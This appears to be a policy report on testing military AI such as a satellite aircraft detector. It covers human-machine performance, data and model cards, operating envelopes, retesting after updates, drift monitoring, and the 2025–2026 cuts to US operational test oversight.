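Tests on a dataset measure the detector's answers, but the mission depends on what people and other equipment do with those answers. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance.

A detector's recall can rise while the team using it finds fewer aircraft. Suppose a region contains 100 aircraft, the detector marks 80 of them, and analysts confirm 95% of those, or 76. They also search the unmarked tiles and find 12 of the other 20 aircraft, for a total of 88. The contractor then delivers a better detector that marks 90, raising recall from 80% to 90%. Impressed by its record, the analysts stop searching the unmarked tiles and confirm 95% of the 90, so they find about 86 aircraft in total.

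A model can also help its users even when it scores poorly by itself. In the 18th Airborne Corps's experiments with Maven, people did better with the software than without it, even though most of the marks it made were wrong. A ministry that judged the software by its score alone might have rejected a useful tool.

Testers can measure some causes of these differences. The Department of Defense lists trust, workload, stress, automation bias (relying too much on a machine) and algorithm aversion (relying on it too little). Measures of how well people and machines work together are less developed. One difficulty is that people struggle to anticipate a trained model's mistakes. An analyst may know to check for half-hidden aircraft that the detector missed, but not expect it to miss one in plain view on an unusual surface.

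Other parts of the system can also turn a tolerable error into a serious one. The guidebook describes two accidents involving Cruise self-driving cars. One car hit an articulated bus, and another dragged a pedestrian during an unnecessary manoeuvre. The analysis it cites found faults in the vision networks and their testing, but also a lack of state standards for such cars and outdated road maps, which a better score on a dataset of street scenes would not have corrected.

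Live trials of the complete system, as in operational testing, are the most direct way to learn what tests on datasets cannot show. For the aircraft detector, analysts would search new images under time pressure, with the usual interruptions, and report to a commander who acts on the results. Such a trial can reveal that the detector's marks arrive too late, or that the analysts have stopped reading them.

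Trials are expensive, so there are few of them. After 20 missions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 14%. Trials also cover only the conditions in the season and places available. If the team records the images, the detector's scores, the marks on the screen and the analysts' decisions, it can find out whether a success came from the detector or from an analyst who ignored it.

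## Using the evidence in acquisition decisions and after model updates

Tests on several datasets give a ministry a score for each condition and a list of gaps. An official then has to decide whether to continue the programme, whether to buy the system and whether to let the force use it. The ministry has to make the last decision repeatedly for a trained model, because the contractor will probably retrain the model and the force may use it somewhere new.

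### The test strategy

A US programme's test strategy sets out how testers will evaluate the system over its whole life. For a system containing AI, the Department of Defense manual requires the strategy to include data cards, model cards and a plan for monitoring the system after fielding. The strategy must also describe how the team will build and maintain the test and independent test datasets, and which measures it will re-evaluate when sensors, data feeds or threats change. If a system contains several models, the strategy must cover each one and their combined results.

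The plans for individual tests must state when and how often the contractor trains the model, and whether training continues during the test. They must also track versions of the data and the model. Without this record, the team may be unable to tell which set of parameters achieved a 95% recall listed in an old report.

The manual is inconsistent about whether cards are required. Paragraph 4.1.a makes them a compulsory part of the strategy, but under paragraph 3.8.c, the programme manager develops them "as necessary". The manual also gives no template, so the team has to decide what to record.

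### Data cards and model cards

A data card explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A card for the aircraft detector's independent test dataset might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Government evaluation only, never training or tuning |
| Holder | Operational test agency; the contractor has no access |
| Origin | Real satellite images from 30 passes; no synthetic images |
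| Contents | 500 aircraft in temperate terrain (25 passes) and 50 in snow (5 passes) |
| Conditions | Temperate: morning and afternoon, steep and shallow angles. Snow: morning and afternoon, steep angle only |
| Known gaps | No desert; no snow at a shallow angle |
| Labels | Two analysts worked separately; a third settled disagreements |
| Overlap | No passes in common with the contractor's data |
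| Uses so far | Version 1 of the detector, once; the contractor learned only "pass" or "fail" |

The last three rows determine how far anyone can trust a score, though they are easy to leave out. The contents alone would not show whether the contractor had already tuned its model to these images.

A model card describes a trained model's intended use, its performance in various conditions and the method used to measure that performance. The detector's card should identify the exact parameters, the threshold for marking a tile and the computer the model ran on. It should also record that the training data contained no snow.

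The contractor usually knows most about the model, so it will probably write the first draft of the model card, which may focus on the conditions in which the model does well. The testers should add their own results. But putting detailed scores from the independent dataset on a card the contractor can read gives away information about the withheld images. It is safer to keep a government version with those scores and a shared version without them.

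### A statement of the operating envelope

The team uses the scores to define the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions in which users may rely on the model. Suppose analysts need a recall of at least 85%, and the team includes a condition only if the whole 95% confidence interval for recall lies above 85%. The intervals below account for several aircraft appearing in the same satellite pass.

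| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Temperate, both angles | Independent data: 95% (89 to 98%) | Accepted |
| Desert, both angles | Contractor's collection only | Provisional |
| Snow, steep angle | Independent data: 60% (38 to 79%) | Not accepted |
| Snow, shallow angle | No real images | Not accepted |

The statement could then read: "Analysts may use version 1 of the model to search daylight satellite images of temperate terrain, and must check every mark. In desert, they must also search the unmarked tiles. They must not rely on the model in snow." The statement should name the satellites that supplied the test images and should lapse if the contractor changes the model.

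"Not accepted" can mean that the model performed poorly or that the testers have no evidence. In snow at a steep angle, the testers have evidence of poor performance, so the ministry would ask for a better model. They have no evidence at a shallow angle, so the ministry would buy images, and a few dozen real ones could change the decision. The table should therefore keep the two rows separate.

Users also have to notice when the system leaves the envelope. An analyst can see snow but may not know the viewing angle unless the software displays it. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. For the detector, the simplest safeguard is probably a warning that the software generates from the image's metadata.

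### Decisions to develop, produce and field

Test results have to reach officials before they make their decisions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, places developmental testing before initial production or deployment, and operational testing before full-rate production or deployment. The test strategy includes a table, called the integrated decision support key, that links planned tests to the decisions they will inform.

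For the aircraft detector, the key might look like this:

| Decision | Most useful evidence | Finding that should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | Validation scores; conditions missing from the training data | The contractor cannot get images of a condition that matters to the mission |
| Buy the system | Shared test dataset; a first run on the independent one | The score falls sharply on the government's images |
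| Let the force use it | Independent dataset by condition; trials with analysts | Recall is too low, or unknown, where the force will operate |

The decision to produce matters less for software than for vehicles, because building a thousand armoured vehicles commits a ministry to a design, while copying a model costs almost nothing. The ministry should therefore give most scrutiny to the contract, which determines whether it can get improvements and data later, and to the decision to field each version.

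Officials often see a short summary of the tests, and the choice of figure can determine their decision. "Recall of 92%" correctly summarises the detector's results on the independent dataset, but it would mislead an official about to send the detector to Norway. A single page could include the envelope table, the consequences of the most likely errors and a list of what the testers could not check, such as the pretraining data.

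### Retesting a new version

The programme manager has to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more operational testing. How much testing it needs depends on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate scores from the stored outputs | Usually none |
| Conversion to run on a smaller computer | All stored datasets, on the new computer | Speed and reliability on that computer |
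| Retraining | All stored datasets, with both versions | A check of the new training images for overlap |
| New sensor | Stored datasets, to confirm that nothing else changed | The same scenes from both sensors |
| New region | None, if the model is the same | Labelled images from the region |

The second row is easy to overlook because the contractor may describe the converted model as the same model. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of converting and compressing the model, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits.

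After retraining, the team should run the old and new versions on the same images and compare them aircraft by aircraft. Suppose the contractor adds snow images to the training data and delivers version 2:

| Test images | Version 1 found | Version 2 found | Only version 1 found | Only version 2 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate, 500 aircraft | 475 | 470 | 15 | 10 |
| Snow, 50 aircraft | 30 | 42 | 2 | 14 |

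Only the aircraft on which the versions disagree help to compare them. In snow, the versions disagreed on 16 aircraft, and version 2 was right on 14 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. In temperate terrain, the split was 15 to 10, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time.

Recall in temperate terrain fell by 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2 points, so version 2 is unlikely to be more than 3 points worse there. If the team had tested the versions on two separate sets of 500 aircraft, the margin would have been almost ±3 points. All these figures assume that the aircraft are independent, so the real margins are wider, especially in snow, where there were only five passes.

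The team should still look at the 15 aircraft that only version 1 found. If 12 of them are bombers, version 2 may have become worse at finding bombers while improving on other types.

Version 2 is clearly better in snow, but its recall there is 84%, with an interval of 71 to 92% even before allowing for the passes, so snow stays outside the operating envelope. The ministry can reasonably replace version 1 with version 2 in temperate terrain, provided the bombers are not a problem, and collect more snow images before it changes the envelope.

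Trials with analysts take longer to repeat than tests on datasets, so the team could skip the trials for a small update that leaves the marks nearly unchanged. If version 2 produced three times as many false alarms, analysts might start to ignore it, and only another trial would show whether they did.

### Sending the detector to a new region

A model can need new tests even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the force wants to use version 1 in North Africa. The contractor trained it on desert images and reports good scores on other images from the same collection, but the government has never tested it on its own images from North Africa.

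The team should first list what is new about the region. The aircraft types, paint and shelters may be new even if the terrain is familiar. Reweighting the existing scores can account for a different mix of known conditions, but it cannot provide a score for an untested condition such as desert.

The next step is to photograph a random sample of the airfields and label the aircraft. If the expected recall is 90%, a sample of 35 independent aircraft would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and a sample of 139 would reduce it to 5. A commander who can't wait for the larger sample might start using the model after testing it on the smaller one, while analysts also search every image themselves. Their work would also produce labels for the larger sample.

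### Growing and replacing the independent dataset

Model scores become harder to compare as the independent test dataset grows. Suppose the team adds 200 aircraft in snow, and version 1 finds 60% of them, as before. Its pooled recall falls from 92% to 83%, although the model has not changed. Comparing version 2's score on the larger dataset with version 1's old score would therefore underestimate the improvement.

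A good solution is to keep a fixed core of images for comparing versions and add fresh images before each important decision. The team should run the old version on the fresh images too, which also gives some warning if later versions have been tuned to the core. Suppose version 1 finds 60% of the aircraft in both the old and new snow images, while a later version finds 95% in the old images but only 80% in the new ones. The new images are probably not just harder, since version 1 did equally well on both sets, so the later version may have adapted to the old ones.

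Frequent updates use up a small dataset quickly. Dwork and colleagues derived a worst-case limit on the chance of a given error. With 550 independent aircraft, the chance of an error of 5 percentage points or more is at most 13% before any feedback. After three pass-or-fail answers, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee. Even if this worst case is unlikely, a programme with monthly updates should save the independent dataset for changes to the envelope.

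The team should retire images that the contractor has seen, that a developer may have trained on, or that no longer resemble the mission. If the force switches satellite companies, the team may have to replace most of the dataset at once, so the budget should include new images and labels for as long as the system is in service.

### Detecting drift in the field

Data drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data that a fielded model receives. The manual requires test organisations to enable its "timely detection" but does not specify a method. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

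Monitoring the metadata takes the least effort. If snow appears in 5% of images in October and 40% in December, the detector is working outside its envelope more often, and the team knows this before anyone has labelled an image. The team can also track the number of marks per image, although a fall may only mean that the enemy has moved its aircraft.

Analysts who check every mark provide better evidence, because their decisions give a running estimate of precision. Suppose they check 200 marks a week and normally confirm 67% of them. The weekly figure then has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The team could investigate whenever it falls more than three standard errors below normal, to under 57%. If true precision dropped to 50%, the team would have about a 97% chance of detecting the drop in the first week. If it dropped only to 62%, the chance would be about 6% a week, and detection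 would take about 16 weeks on average. The team could detect such a small change sooner by keeping a running total of the weekly shortfalls.

Precision also falls when aircraft become rarer, so lower precision does not prove that the detector has become worse. Checking the marks does not reveal the aircraft that the detector missed, so analysts also have to search a random sample of the unmarked tiles to estimate recall.

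That takes a lot of work. In the earlier example with 1,000 tiles, the detector missed 10 aircraft. If analysts searched 500 unmarked tiles a week, they would typically find about five missed aircraft. If recall fell from 80% to 60%, they would find about ten. One week's result could easily be due to chance, but over four weeks the difference between about 21 and 42 would be easy to see. The analysts also have to be better than the detector at finding these aircraft, or they will miss the same ones.

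The test organisations must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts, switching the model off and returning to an earlier version. An earlier version helps if the latest update caused the drop in performance. If snow or a new kind of camouflage caused it, the earlier version may do even worse, so the team should test both versions on recent images before switching.

### US rules and oversight in late 2026

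The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, still listed DoDM 5000.101 without changes in its *DoW Manuals & Publications* in July 2026. However, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which wrote the manual, had announced plans to "reexamine and overhaul" its test policy and manuals in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). A programme starting now should follow the manual but also write the dataset rules it needs into its own contract and test strategy, in case the manual changes.

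The office is much smaller than when it wrote the manual. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation, saying that some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader.

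The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered some of the posts it lost. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts do not explain all of that drop. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended.

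The reorganisation also affected access to old test data. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the department's raw test data, and the office lost access for about two months when its support contract stopped. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. Access matters particularly for trained models, because a team can't test a new version on stored images it can't reach.

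The test office used to publish yearly reports on individual weapons, but Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that it removed them all from its website. Without them, outsiders depend on press reports, such as those on Maven, which lack the details a model card would give.

### The case for faster fielding

The Department of War (2026) argues in its January AI strategy that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive the manual's rules on datasets, which are department policy, but it could not waive the legal requirement for the test office to approve operational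 test plans for major programmes.

The strategy also calls for the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This target mainly concerns general-purpose models from commercial developers, and the manual does not cover generative AI. But the target shows how little time the department wants to spend testing an update.

Slow approval can leave users with a worse model. If version 2 of the aircraft detector waits three months for approval, analysts who already use version 1 in snow will spend that time with a tool that finds 60% of the aircraft instead of 84%. A model can also go out of date while it waits. For example, a long approval process would have held up the overnight retraining of Maven's algorithms for Ukraine.

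GAO also sees problems with slow, late testing. Its 2025 report found that major US weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. GAO recommends involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting user feedback throughout. But it does not regard testing as the main cause of delay, because programmes often start with unrealistic plans and the problems become visible during testing.

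The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, it separately ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements.

### The case for independent testing

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle failed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. In a letter released in August (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urge the department to reverse the cuts. They cite GAO's finding that the cuts increase the risk that weapons will reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls".

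The argument for independence is stronger for trained models, because finding leakage or a shortcut requires separate data held outside the programme and specialists to examine it. The test office's remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well.

Programmes may also escape oversight. Staff at the test office told GAO (2026) they worried that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to Warren and Norcross, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026.

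GAO identified a risk, but Scanlon notes that it did not confirm any case in which the cuts led to a faulty system reaching the field. This is weak reassurance, because such cases may have gone unrecorded. It is too early to say how much harm the cuts have done.

The two sides are partly talking about different work. An independent agency can rerun a new version of the detector on stored images in hours, which is fast enough for any reasonable deadline. Collecting winter images, labelling them and organising trials takes months. A ministry that wants speed should therefore pay for independent datasets before it needs them. Cutting the testers' staff makes this preparation harder and saves little time on each update.

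The test office now wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three. DOT&E argued in an earlier plan that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of AI models. Testers who join a programme early can ask for images of missing conditions while there is still time to collect them. But if "integrated" testing means that everyone shares all the images, the programme will no longer have an independent test dataset. The teams can share plans, metadata formats and most results while keeping the test images separate.

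### Monitoring in practice

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how the department applies its principles for responsible AI. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO looked closely at a small selection, including automatic target recognition.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's survey of ten of these uses. Seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. Monitoring plans are supposed to exist before fielding, so three "don't know" answers out of ten are a bad sign, although they would be less worrying if the systems were at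 an early stage, as some may have been.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In August 2025, the department moved the wider AI organisation, the Chief Digital and AI Office, under its research and engineering branch, and by November 2026 the organisation had a new name, abbreviated to SIO. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want SIO to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

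GAO found that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as those about contract terms for testing and data rights, so one programme could repeat another's mistakes.

### British and NATO rules

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, issued in November 2024, puts the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. Under the principle of reliability, a system must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must review and test those limits regularly, particularly when the system learns or enters a new context. A detector moved from Europe to the desert would therefore need new evidence even if nobody had retrained it.

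NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are broader. They call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and steps to reduce unintended bias in datasets.

Unlike the American manual, neither set of principles divides the evidence into four datasets or specifies who should hold the test images. A ministry that relies on the principles alone would have to put those rules in its contracts. Allies could also test each other's models. Norway, for example, could run the aircraft detector on its own winter images and return only the scores. Those images would be a good check of whether the detector relies on shortcuts, as well as whether it works in snow.
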